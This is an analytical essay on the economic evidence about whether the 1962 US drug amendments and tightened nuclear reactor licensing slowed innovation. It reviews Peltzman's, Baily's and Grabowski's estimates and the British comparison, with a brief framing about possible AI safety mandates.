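# Did Safety Mandates Slow Innovation? Evidence from US Drug and Nuclear Regulation, and What It Suggests for AI

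## The two safety mandates and how slower innovation is measured

In the United States, a company needs federal approval to sell a new medicine or run a nuclear reactor. Both requirements became much more demanding within about a decade. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs work, and around 1970 the review of new reactors became longer and far more detailed. Fewer new drugs reached patients in the years that followed, and utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978. Economists have disagreed since the early 1970s about how much of each decline, if any, the safety mandates caused. Much of the disagreement is over what to count and what to compare it with.

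Whether safety mandates slow innovation is being debated again because governments and AI companies are discussing whether developers of the most capable systems should have to do a set amount of safety work or pass an official review before release. No such rule has been in force long enough to measure its effect on AI research, so people on both sides cite drug and nuclear regulation as precedents.

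### Drug law before and after 1962

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but did not have to show that it worked. If the agency did not reject the drug within sixty days, it was approved automatically, as the Duke University economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

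The Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962 ("the 1962 amendments") added that test. The statute, *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962), requires the government to refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it will have the effect claimed on its label. It defines such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. In practice this meant controlled trials in patients. The FDA also applied the standard to drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and manufacturers had to stop selling the ones that failed (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025, *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*).

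The amendments also gave the FDA power over research on people. Before a trial could start, the company had to submit results from animal and other laboratory tests that were good enough to justify it. The doctors running the trial had to agree in writing to supervise the patients, and had to obtain the patients' consent unless they judged this not feasible or against the patients' interests.

A company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not responded to its application. The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing. This deadline seems to have had little force, since Grabowski and colleagues, using data they call crude, put the average approval time after 1967 at about 27 months.

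The trigger was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. The FDA had never approved it, but about 20,000 Americans had taken it by 1962 in an unregulated clinical trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA identified 17 American cases of birth defects, according to *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

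Senator Estes Kefauver had by then spent years on hearings about high drug prices, extravagant advertising and the poor evidence behind many medicines. Thalidomide put the drug law "in play", as Robert Temple said in an FDA history, and Kefauver's bill passed without its price controls. The efficacy rule addressed the poor evidence Kefauver had been investigating rather than the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the 1938 act already covered unsafe drugs. An opinion article from the Cato Institute, hostile to the 1962 amendments, quotes two drug researchers who doubt that the new rules would have kept thalidomide off the market, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect and trials of normal size might have missed it. The article concludes that the law had almost nothing to do with the disaster, which goes too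 far, because the new controls on human trials did address the way thalidomide had reached Americans. But the efficacy rule still served a separate purpose, and this affects how to read the later estimates. Much of the burden that economists attributed to a drug safety law probably came from having to prove that drugs work.

### The two-step reactor license

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), written by two historians at the AEC's successor agency, describes the procedure. A utility first applied for a construction permit. It did not need a finished design yet, only enough information to give the AEC "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site without undue risk to the public. Once the utility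 had built the plant and the AEC had found that it met the safety requirements, the utility received an operating license and could load fuel.

The AEC split the decision this way because reactor technology was young. It wanted companies to try several designs and to start building while its staff worked on the open safety questions. But a utility could spend a great deal of money on a plant and then learn that it had to change the plant.

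By the 1970s, the permit stage alone involved four reviews, according to Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979). The agency's staff reviewed safety, a committee of outside experts reviewed it again, and there were also antitrust and environmental reviews. The environmental review grew much larger after a 1971 court ruling. Public hearings followed the reviews, and work on the reactor itself could not begin until the permit was issued. Up to 1978, the regulator required design changes in every application it approved. It could also order a retrofit, meaning a change to a reactor already licensed or under construction, to meet a newer rule. Cohen counted two major retrofits by 1978, fewer than their reputation suggests.

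The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, an arrangement critics compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. Congress broke up the agency in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*), while a separate agency took over research and promotion. The NRC kept the two-step license. In 1989 it added the option of a single combined license (NRC, *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*), long after the reactors of the 1960s and 1970s had gone through the old system.

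Reviews had already lengthened under the AEC, so the change of agency cannot explain the first slowdown. No other single event marks the start of the tougher regime either. Nuclear regulation tightened in many steps, some through the courts and some through changes in how the staff worked. This makes a before-and-after comparison much harder than it is for the drug law, which has a date, so economists can at least compare the years on either side of it.

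### What to count

Researchers usually measure drug innovation by counting new chemical entities (NCEs), which are drugs whose active ingredient has never been marketed before. The count excludes new combinations of old drugs, new dosage forms and new brand names. It is easy to make but hard to interpret, because a breakthrough counts the same as a minor variation.

Figures from Grabowski and colleagues show that whether drug innovation appears to have slowed depends on the measure. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the number of NCEs introduced in the United States fell from 233 to 76, and their share of all prescription drug sales fell slightly more steeply, from 20 percent to 5.5 percent. But average annual sales per NCE rose from about $1.7 million to $3.2 million. Taken alone, that increase would suggest that innovation had improved.

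R&D productivity, the number of NCEs per unit of inflation-adjusted research spending, accounts for effort, which the count and the sales figures do not. Because drugs take years to develop, Grabowski and colleagues begin by dividing the NCEs of a given year by average research spending four to six years earlier. Industry spending rose severalfold while the count fell, so productivity dropped much further than the count did. However, the lag between spending and introduction probably lengthened over the period, and the denominator includes all drug research, although by one estimate only about half of it went toward NCEs. If that share stayed roughly constant, including the other research makes the level of productivity wrong but not the trend.

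The cost of one new drug is the inverse of productivity, so a rule that halves productivity doubles that cost. Economists call this a cost multiple of 2.

Reactors require two other measures, licensing time and reactor orders. Licensing time is the wait between applying for a construction permit and getting it, and orders are utilities' own decisions to buy. The table lists Cohen's average licensing times alongside the order counts from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

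| Year | Months from application to permit, for applications filed that year (Cohen) | Reactors ordered that year (Energy Information Administration) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 13 | 20 |
| 1970 | 37.7 | 14 |
| 1973 | 26.8 | 42 |

Licensing took twice as long for applicants in 1973 as for those in 1966, yet utilities ordered twice as many reactors in 1973. Slow licensing may still have prevented some orders, but other factors clearly increased orders by more. The measured licensing times also depend on the method. Walker and Wellock report an average of just over 18 months by 1970, half of Cohen's figure. The difference is most likely because Cohen sorted cases by year of application, so his 1970 figure covers permits mostly issued in 1973.

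Orders are also a poor measure of how many plants utilities finished. Utilities ordered 259 reactors and had cancelled 124 of them by 2003, according to the Energy Information Administration. Counting operating reactors would date the slowdown too late, because their number kept rising until 1990, twelve years after orders stopped, as plants from the earlier boom came into service.

Overnight cost is what a reactor would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest during construction. It includes extra concrete, pumps and labor, but leaves out most of the cost of delay. Cohen cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each month's delay in obtaining a permit cost about a third of one percent of the total construction bill, counting only interest and replacement electricity. At that rate, the 25 months added between 1966 and 1970 would cost roughly 8 percent of the bill, none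 of which would appear in the overnight cost. A rule requiring a second backup cooling system, by contrast, would raise overnight cost even if the regulator approved the plant immediately.

### New designs and repeat orders

There is a further difference between the two industries. Economists usually define an innovation as the first commercial use of a new or improved product, and Cohen treats its later spread as part of the same process. For judging a safety rule it helps to keep these apart. An NCE count registers only new products, and a company that makes another billion tablets of an old drug adds nothing to it. Reactor orders mostly register the spread of one existing technology, the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant and which the US Navy had developed for submarines. (The plants were not exact copies. Utilities in the late 1960s were ordering units several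 times larger than any with a long operating record.)

Only one privately owned American power reactor departed from that technology, the gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado. Its owner applied for a construction permit in 1966 and waited 23 months, against an average of 13 for that year. A single plant proves little, and some conventional plants also had long waits, but Cohen's explanation is plausible: reviewers need more time for an unfamiliar design, and the first utility to propose it bears the burden while they learn. It is easier to repeat a design that has already been approved. The owners of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona obtained permits in May 1976 for three units that were to start up in 1982, 1984 and 1986, and after that they had little reason to change the design of the later ones. So a licensing rule could discourage new kinds of plant without changing the number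 of plants, an effect that order counts would not show.

### Compared with what?

Even when an economist has chosen a measure and has good data, the rule's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule. The outcome without the rule, which nobody observed, is called the counterfactual. Ideally, as Grabowski and colleagues put it, one would watch American drug innovation in "two states of the world", one with the 1962 amendments and one without them.

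The estimated effect of a safety law depends heavily on how much output we assume there would have been without it, as an invented example shows. Firms in a country bring out 50 new drugs in the year before the law and 20 in a year a decade after it. They spend $100 million on research in each of those two years, so the cost per drug rises from $2 million to $5 million. Three economists accept these figures but disagree about what would have happened without the law. The first assumes that output would have stayed at 50, which means the law prevented 30 drugs a year and its cost multiple is 2.5. The second thinks that the easier discoveries were running out and output would have fallen to 30 anyway, which means the law prevented 10 drugs a year and the multiple is 1.5. The third expects that better science would have raised output to 60 on the same spending, which means the law prevented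 40 drugs a year and the multiple is 3.

Real cases are harder to interpret, because the event that prompts a law can itself change behavior. After thalidomide, doctors and drug companies might well have grown more cautious even under the old rules. In the nuclear case, the 1973 oil embargo upset utilities' forecasts of electricity demand only a few years after licensing tightened.

### Approval gates and safety shares

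The drug and nuclear laws both use approval gates, which bar a company from selling or operating until the regulator is satisfied. The 1962 drug amendments put one gate before human trials and another before sale, and reactor licensing puts one before construction and another before operation. Neither law set a minimum safety share, a different kind of rule that would require a developer to devote a given fraction of its research resources to safety. A drug company could spend as much or as little on testing as it liked, provided the evidence was good enough.

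Under a share, a developer knows in advance how much it must spend on safety. If the share is a fifth of its research budget, it stays a fifth whatever the researchers find. Spending under a gate is harder to predict because it depends on what the regulator requires, and the developer can also lose money through delay or refusal. Delay can leave less time to sell a product under patent. Hemphill and Sampat give the example of a drug patented in 1970 whose trials ended in 1975, which left its owner 12 of the patent's 17 years to earn back the money. Even after approving a drug, the FDA can withdraw approval under the 1962 amendments if new evidence goes against it. A share avoids these delays and risks because it requires no approval, but for the same reason it offers no assurance about the product. A developer that has spent the required amount may release what it has built even if the safety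 research went badly.

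## The fall in new drugs after 1962 and the first estimates

Companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities (NCEs) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. These figures come from Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose article *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) became the best-known study of the 1962 amendments. Grabowski and colleagues found a similar drop using lists from the firm Paul de Haen, Inc. Their five-year totals fell from 233 in 1957–61 (about 47 a year) to 93 in 1962–66 (about 19 a year) and 76 in 1967–71 (about 15 a year).

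The FDA's own count fell by 30 percent, compared with about 60 percent in Peltzman's figures. It averaged 19 a year for 1951–62 and 13 a year for 1963–70, according to the FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present*. The table gives yearly averages. "Other new drugs" are mostly new combinations of existing ingredients and copies of existing drugs under new brand names.

| Years | NCEs (Peltzman) | NCEs (FDA, years ending in June) | Other new drugs (Peltzman) |
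|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 17 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 18.5 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 21.5 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 14 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 12.5 | 69 |

Peltzman's NCE count is fairly close to the FDA's after 1962 but about twice as high for the 1950s. The FDA table gives 32 for 1950, a figure taken from de Haen, and 10 for 1951, the first year from the agency's own files. The change of source probably explains most of that drop, with the agency counting more narrowly than de Haen did. Peltzman and Grabowski and colleagues all used the larger counts. The fall after 1962 is much smaller in the FDA's counts.

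### When the decline began

NCE introductions had been rising slightly until a sharp and lasting decline began in 1963. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, calls this decline Peltzman's most memorable finding. Its timing fits a response to the law passed in October 1962.

But the total number of new drugs began to fall well before the law. The FDA approved 346 applications in fiscal year 1956 and only 109 in fiscal year 1962, which ended more than three months before the amendments passed. Companies also submitted fewer applications, with 606 in 1955 and 262 in 1961. Most of this earlier decline was in combinations and copies, as the last column of the table suggests. The amendments cannot have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it.

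For NCEs, the evidence that the decline began before the law is weak. The FDA's count dropped from 23 to 16 in the last fiscal year before the law, but that was only one year, and the count had also been 16 in 1957.

The number of introductions fell immediately, even though companies had done most of the research on the drugs of 1963 before the amendments passed. If the law had only made new projects more expensive, the number should have declined gradually, over the years when those projects would have reached the market. The immediate fall suggests that companies also dropped or had to postpone drugs that were nearly ready. Postponement alone should have been followed by a recovery once the late drugs were approved, but Peltzman's average for 1967–70 was slightly lower than for 1963–66.

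### Peltzman's forecast

To estimate how many drugs the law had prevented, Peltzman had to predict how many would have been introduced without it. He applied to drugs the economist Jacob Schmookler's idea that invention responds to the size of the market. As Grabowski and colleagues describe his model, the number of new drugs depends, after a delay, on measures of demand such as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services.

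Peltzman fitted this relationship to the years 1948–1962. He then used the actual demand figures for the years after 1962 to calculate how many NCEs would have appeared if the relationship had held, and got about 41 a year. Only 16 a year appeared, a shortfall of 25, or about 60 percent. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

The forecast of 41 is almost the same as the actual average before the law, 42, so the model adds less to a simple before-and-after comparison than one might expect. It does help rule out a shrinking market for medicines as the reason companies brought out fewer drugs. But it assumes that everything else affecting drug discovery would have stayed as it was in the 1950s.

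*Drug Regulations*, an early summary in the libertarian magazine Reason, credited Peltzman's model with correctly "predicting" the main changes in innovation before 1962. This is weaker support than it seems, because Peltzman had fitted the model to those same years. He had at most fifteen annual observations, and there was no later period without the amendments to test the forecast against.

### A tax of 5 to 10 percent

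Peltzman also estimated whether the amendments had helped or hurt consumers. The amendments were meant to protect consumers from ineffective drugs, so a fall in the number of new drugs was not necessarily a loss.

Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors and patients before 1962, demand for a new drug should have been too high at first and then fallen as people found out that it did not work. As Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman used market shares and prices to estimate how much of the new drugs people would buy at each price, shortly after launch and again four years later. He found little difference between the two estimates and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He put the benefit of lower spending on ineffective drugs at roughly $100 million a year.

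Peltzman estimated the losses by comparing demand for new drugs at launch before and after 1962. The demand curve was lower after 1962, and he treated the drop as a loss of consumer surplus, which is the gap between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. He estimated this loss at $300–400 million a year and attributed it partly to the smaller number of new drugs and partly to the new limits on what companies could claim about them. He added a further $50 million for higher prices, since fewer new drugs were competing with the old ones.

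The figures that Seidman lists give a net loss of $250–350 million a year, which is in the lower half of Peltzman's overall range. Reason reports that range as $250–500 million, or 5 to 10 percent of annual drug purchases, which implies purchases of about $5 billion. Peltzman's often repeated comparison with a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs comes from these percentages.

The range leaves out both the disasters that stricter testing might prevent and the harm done by delaying major advances. Peltzman considered these separately, and more speculatively. He argued that a delay costing about $1 billion, for a drug as important as streptomycin was against tuberculosis, was at least as likely as a $100 million benefit from preventing another thalidomide. The main estimate is calculated from market demand and doesn't count patients helped or harmed. Reason's *Spotlight*, an admiring profile from 1976,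 describes the $300–400 million as a net cost in preventable sickness and death. On Seidman's account this is wrong, because the figure was a gross loss of consumer surplus.

The size of the net loss depends heavily on how much of the fall in new drugs the law caused. If the amendments caused only half of the $300–400 million loss, and the other two figures are right, the net loss shrinks to $100–150 million, or 2 to 3 percent of purchases. It disappears only if the amendments caused about a sixth or less of the $300–400 million. So Peltzman could have been wrong about much of the shortfall and still right that consumers lost on balance, provided that the benefit was as small as $100 million.

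There is another reason to doubt that figure. Seidman points out that doctors generally learn little from their own experience of a drug without large controlled experiments, and that they rely heavily on what the manufacturer tells them. If so, steady sales after four years may mean either that the drugs worked or that nobody could tell whether they did. A later reply to Peltzman, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, makes the related argument that without a referee to set standards for trials, cheap, poor trials drive out expensive, good ones. This seems a serious weakness in the demand-curve test, although Peltzman also used experts' ratings of drugs.

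### What the forecast left out

The main objection to the forecast is that its model includes the demand for drugs but not how hard or expensive they are to discover. Any change in supply after 1962 is therefore counted in the shortfall that Peltzman attributed to the law. Grabowski and colleagues made this criticism but agreed that regulation had reduced innovation.

One proposed explanation for the fall was research depletion, the idea that companies had already made the easier discoveries. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued that biomedical knowledge was in many areas "on a plateau" and that dramatic progress would have to wait for new basic science (Grabowski, *Drug Regulation and Innovation*). Skeptics replied that the government was spending heavily on basic science, which should have been creating new opportunities.

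Testing was also becoming more thorough for scientific reasons. An Eli Lilly scientist argued that companies would have adopted the new, costlier safety tests voluntarily to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Some figures in Seidman suggest that the burden was already growing. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages to the FDA for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968. These were different kinds of drugs, so the comparison is rough. Still, the first increase was proportionally much larger than the second, and it came under the old law or within weeks of the new one.

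Thalidomide itself may also have reduced the number of new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that after such a catastrophe doctors would be less willing to prescribe new drugs and companies less willing to risk their reputations on them. He thought introductions would have dropped even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years. This is also a problem for the demand side of Peltzman's model, because his measures covered prescriptions for all drugs. They would not have detected a shift to older medicines if doctors wrote as many prescriptions as before.

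McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, where the article had first appeared. The comment had the same title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, and Peltzman replied to it. Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings at which FDA officials and several economists attacked the results. Reason concluded that the criticism left Peltzman's methods undamaged, which is hard to accept because his model leaves Lebergott's point unanswered. The study was influential despite the criticism, and Mulligan notes that the 1975 *Economic Report of the President* cited it when criticizing the cost of existing laws.

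In 1976 Richard Crout, the director of the FDA's drug bureau, acknowledged that regulation reduces innovation: "Indeed it does. It must." *The Impact of Regulation on Industrial Innovation* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1979) quotes him as adding that what mattered was whether the rules served a higher purpose while inhibiting research as little as possible. By the time Crout spoke, the factual dispute was mostly about how much of the decline to attribute to regulation.

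### Baily's production function

The economist Martin Baily had already tried to separate regulation from depletion in *Research and Development Costs and Returns* (1972), the first published statistical analysis of the amendments' effect on drug innovation. He used a production function, an equation that relates output to the resources that go into producing it. In this case the output was NCEs that US companies had discovered and introduced, and the input was the industry's research spending. Baily estimated the equation on data for 1954–1969, and Grabowski and colleagues report the result:

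log(N/E) = 4.708 − 1.337 D − 0.03854 P

N is the number of new chemical entities (NCEs) in a given year and E is research spending four to six years earlier, so N/E is R&D productivity. The equation's dependent variable is the natural logarithm of N/E.

D is a dummy variable for regulation. Baily set it to 0 through 1961 and to 1 from 1962 onward. The amendments passed in October 1962, so he counted a year that fell mostly under the old law as a year of strict regulation. Peltzman had put 1962 in the earlier period.

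P stands for research depletion, which nobody can observe directly. As a proxy, Baily used the average number of new drugs introduced per year from seven to thirteen years earlier. For 1965, P is the average for 1952–58. Baily reasoned that if companies had found more drugs in those years, fewer easy ones remained, and estimated that each extra drug per year in that average reduced later productivity by about 4 percent.

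The coefficient on D means that the logarithm of productivity falls by 1.337 when D changes from 0 to 1 and P stays the same. Productivity is therefore multiplied by e^−1.337, or about 0.26, so a given research budget yields roughly a quarter as many drugs. The cost of each drug rises by a factor of e^1.337, or 3.8.

The figure of 3.8, which Baily's article does not state, comes from holding depletion constant in the equation. A table in the article implies that costs rose by a factor of 2.35 from 1962. Grabowski and colleagues object that this smaller number mixes the effects of regulation and depletion, and that it depends on the dubious assumption that depletion affected costs only about half as much after 1962 as before.

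The cost of one successful drug includes the cost of the failures, which helps explain how extra trials could produce a multiple that large. According to estimates that Grabowski and colleagues cite, about one in three drugs that entered clinical testing in the 1950s reached the market, and by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. A company therefore had to test more than three times as many candidates for each success, even before any increase in the cost of a test. Some of the additional failures may have been drugs that did not work, which the law was supposed to stop.

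Statistical error alone leaves a wide range around 3.8. The coefficient is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be zero, but two standard errors either way gives multiples from about 2.5 to 6. The equation's assumptions add to the doubt. It treats regulation as a single jump in 1962, equally large in every later year, although the FDA's approval times kept lengthening until about 1967. It allows for past discoveries using up opportunities, but not for new science creating them. D measures whatever was different, on average, about the years from 1962 onward once P is taken into account, which could include caution after thalidomide and more demanding toxicology as well as regulation.

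### Five more years of data

Grabowski and colleagues tested the equation by re-estimating it on data for 1954–1974. If Baily had successfully separated the effects of regulation and depletion, adding five more years of data should have changed the estimates only slightly.

| | Baily, 1954–1969 | Re-estimate, 1954–1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on regulation (D) | −1.337 | −2.26 |
| Implied cost multiple | 3.8 | 9.6 |
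| Coefficient on depletion (P) | −0.03854 | −0.003 |
| Is the depletion term statistically significant? | Yes | No |
| Share of variation explained | 95% | 88% |

The depletion term shrank almost to zero, and the regulation coefficient rose to 2.26. Converted as before, that gives a cost multiple of 9.6, well outside the range of 2.5 to 6 implied by the statistical error in Baily's estimate. Grabowski and colleagues tried several other forms of the equation, and the depletion variable was not significant in any of them.

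This result seems to come from the way Baily constructed P. For 1969, P is the average for 1956–62, when companies were introducing many drugs. For 1974, it is the average for 1961–67, mostly lean years after the law. On Peltzman's counts, P would have fallen from about 43 to about 24 between those two dates. Baily's original coefficient implies that such a fall should have roughly doubled productivity, as if a few slow years had replenished the supply of easy discoveries. Productivity instead fell by about a quarter between 1966–70 and 1970–74, so the new estimate gave P almost no weight. This discredits P as a proxy for depletion, but it is weak evidence that depletion never happened or that regulation did even more damage than Baily thought.

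Once the depletion term is close to zero, the equation does little more than compare average productivity before and after 1962, and it attributes nearly all of the difference to D. It is hard to believe that regulation alone had so large an effect. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate by L. H. Sarett that development costs per NCE rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972. That is also a factor of 9.6, but it includes inflation and every other cause as well as regulation.

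A steady decline unrelated to the law could also produce a large coefficient. If productivity had fallen by 10 percent every year from 1954 to 1974 and Congress had never passed the amendments, average productivity for 1962–74 would still have been only about a third of the 1954–61 average, because the midpoints of the two periods are ten and a half years apart. An equation with a dummy variable for 1962 and no working measure of the trend would then give a cost multiple of about 3.

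Baily's multiple of 3.8 could be close to the truth, but the equation cannot establish it because the estimate changes so much with the choice of final year. American data alone offered no good way to tell a lasting effect of the law from a decline that was happening anyway. Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain, which had not adopted the amendments, to estimate the effect of the other causes.

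## Separating the drug law from other causes of the decline

Critics of the early estimates proposed four other explanations for the fall in new drugs: only worthless drugs had disappeared, research opportunities were running out, thalidomide had led to more caution, and safety tests that companies would have run anyway were becoming more expensive.

The depletion of research opportunities, thalidomide and better testing should have affected Britain as well as the United States, so comparing the two countries can help separate their effects from those of the law. The comparison cannot show whether the missing drugs were any good, so economists had to look at the drugs themselves to find out.

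### The quality of the missing drugs

The FDA at first denied that there had been a real decline. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in October 1974 that "truly important, significant, and unique" drugs had reached the market at a fairly stable rate for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this. Medical experts had no agreed list of important drugs, but most academics' lists showed a marked decline, as did at least one earlier FDA ranking.

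Peltzman tested a related idea, that the law had mainly kept out drugs that did not work. He used ratings from hospitals, from expert panels employed by state welfare agencies and from the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs. By these ratings, fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If the law had removed all the ineffective drugs and nothing else, the yearly number of NCEs would have dropped from 42 to about 38, but it dropped to 16. Companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked before 1962, so the experts may have approved of some that a controlled trial would have shown to be ineffective. But such errors could explain the fall only if the experts were wrong about a very large number of drugs.

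Sales figures also count against the idea that the law mainly removed minor products. If it had, the average share of sales for the remaining drugs should have risen. In the data of Grabowski and colleagues, it fell from about 0.09 percent of all prescription drug sales for the average NCE of 1957–61 to about 0.07 percent for the average NCE of 1967–71. A drug for a rare disease can be important without selling much, but this could hide an improvement in quality only if companies had switched to rare diseases on a large scale.

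The best evidence on the FDA's side comes from Cohen, Katz and Beck (1975), in *Innovation and Foreign Investment Behavior of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry*. (This is not the Cohen who studied reactor licensing.) They classified the drugs that 22 leading American companies introduced from 1963 to 1972 as innovative or imitative, based on each drug's chemistry and action in the body. They counted 30 innovative drugs in 1963–67 and found no downward trend over those five years. Two unpublished studies that used different definitions also showed no downward trend.

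However, the count begins in 1963, so it cannot show whether companies had introduced more innovative drugs before the law. The count also fell to 18 in 1968–72, while the same companies' imitations rose from 52 to 94. A law that mainly screened out trivial products should have had the opposite effect.

The FDA's review of older drugs seems at first to offer a more direct test. The agency enlisted the National Academy of Sciences to help apply the 1962 standard to drugs approved since 1938, and the Academy organized 180 specialists into 30 panels. By the early 1980s the program had assessed more than 3,400 drugs, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*.

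Most of these cannot have been new chemicals. Cohen and colleagues reproduce Paul de Haen's yearly lists, which contain 4,399 products introduced from 1950 to 1962. Only 526 were new chemical entities (NCEs), and the rest were combinations and duplicates of existing drugs. So the panels could have failed a large share of the old products without contradicting Peltzman's finding that few NCEs were ineffective. Taking a useless combination off the market benefits patients, but it doesn't change how many new chemicals companies discover.

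### Rising costs before the law

Research depletion is an old idea in economics. Simon Kuznets argued in 1930 that an industry's potential for invention eventually runs out as its techniques approach a plateau. By the early 1970s, some people in the drug industry thought this had happened to their field. Cohen and colleagues quote one who predicted in 1973 that the golden age of drugs would never return, while de Haen, whose firm compiled the lists, thought the plateau was temporary.

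If the easier discoveries were running out, there should be signs of it before October 1962. De Haen's yearly counts do show a decline, from 63 NCEs introduced in 1959 to 45 in 1960, 39 in 1961 and 27 in 1962. Peltzman's average of 44 for those four years obscures it. De Haen's larger count is somewhat better evidence that the decline began before the law than the FDA's narrower count, which gave only weak evidence. It is still not conclusive, because 1959 was an exceptional year, 39 was an ordinary number for the 1950s, and only the 1962 figure was clearly low.

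Slower reviews may explain part of that last drop. Grabowski and colleagues put the average approval time at 7 months through 1961 and 9.3 months in 1962, though they extrapolated some of these figures. A delay of 2.3 months would push about a fifth of a year's drugs into the following year, lowering the count from 39 to about 32. The FDA could therefore have caused some of the decline before Congress changed the law.

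Research costs are clearer evidence that the law was not the only cause of the decline. Cohen and colleagues report that research spending per NCE grew by about 20 percent a year from 1951 to 1962, fast enough to double in less than four years. By the early 1970s, they put the growth at about 30 percent a year. Ten years of growth at 30 percent would leave spending per NCE about 2.2 times as high as ten years at 20 percent. This is a crude figure for the combined effect of everything that changed after 1962, and if the growth rates include inflation, part of it reflects rising prices.

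The decline was also very uneven across types of drug. Barry Bloom's comparison of 1957–62 with 1963–67, which Cohen and colleagues cite, found that the number of new drugs fell markedly in nine categories, including antihistamines, cough medicines, diuretics, corticosteroids and drugs for nausea. The number fell slightly for tranquilizers and stimulants, and did not fall for antibiotics or cancer drugs. Companies already sold good products in many of the nine categories, as one would expect if the opportunities there were exhausted.

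But a costly new rule could produce much the same pattern. If every new drug becomes more expensive to develop, companies will first drop the projects with the smallest expected profits, which are likely to include another antihistamine in a crowded market. The burden of proof also varied between categories. Grabowski and colleagues note that it is presumably much easier to show that an antibiotic works than that a heart drug does. So the differences between categories are consistent with depletion but do not rule out the law as a cause.

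Schmidt's main evidence for depletion was that new drugs had also become rarer in England, France and Germany. European countries had not adopted the American amendments, so he took the decline there as a sign of a worldwide shortage of discoveries. But regulation could also have contributed to the European decline. Britain, at least, had tightened its own rules in the 1960s, and many of the new drugs sold in Europe came from American laboratories. If American rules reduced those laboratories' output, fewer new drugs would reach Europe too.

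In Britain this effect was large. Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) that the number of American-origin NCEs introduced there fell from 57 in 1960–62 to 24 in 1966–68. A count of all new drugs sold in Britain is therefore a poor measure of what would have happened without the American law, and a better comparison leaves out the American discoveries.

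### Thalidomide and better testing

Lebergott's argument that thalidomide would have reduced the number of new drugs under any law has had lasting support. Gieringer was a strong critic of the FDA, but in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) he agreed there was a good case that the slowdown was partly the industry's voluntary response to public demand for safer drugs, a view he credited to the economic historian Peter Temin.

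Caution after the thalidomide disaster explains a sudden drop in new drugs better than depletion does, but it explains less well why the number stayed low. De Haen counted 16 NCEs in 1963 and 11 in 1972, a decade after the scandal. A lasting change in doctors' habits or in companies' fear of lawsuits could account for this, but then British companies should have changed too. Grabowski and colleagues thought the reaction might have been stronger in Britain than in the United States, because thalidomide had directly affected Britain.

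Better testing is hard to separate from regulation even in principle. Harold Clymer, of the drug company Smith Kline & French, said that the industry's science had become more rigorous and more likely to find hazards in an experimental drug. That alone would have caused some of the extra failures and expense. A company may also collect more data than the FDA requires, whether out of caution, to win approval abroad, or to help sell the drug. For this reason, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Pharmaceutical R&D* (1993), a study for Congress, warned against attributing the whole cost of clinical trials to regulation. But regulators can demand a test only after scientists have invented it, so better science can raise the cost of complying with an unchanged law.

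### Why Britain

Grabowski and colleagues wanted a country as similar as possible to the United States but with drug rules like the American ones before 1962, and Britain was the best candidate. Its drug companies spent heavily on research and had produced several important medicines, and its doctors were well trained. News of discoveries spread quickly between the two countries. If easy discoveries were running out, both countries should have been affected.

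Until 1963, Britain regulated new drugs more lightly than the United States had since 1938. A company could sell a new drug once it had registered it with the Ministry of Health. A committee classified the drug's medical value afterward, and the National Health Service could discourage doctors from prescribing drugs of "unproven value". In 1963 Britain set up a committee to review the safety of drugs before sale, which made its regulation roughly as strict as American regulation had been before the 1962 amendments. Companies still did not have to prove that a drug worked, and they submitted their plans for human trials voluntarily. The Medicines Act made both compulsory from 1971.

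Grabowski and colleagues therefore used British data only up to 1970 to estimate how fast productivity would have fallen without the American law. They assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline before then.

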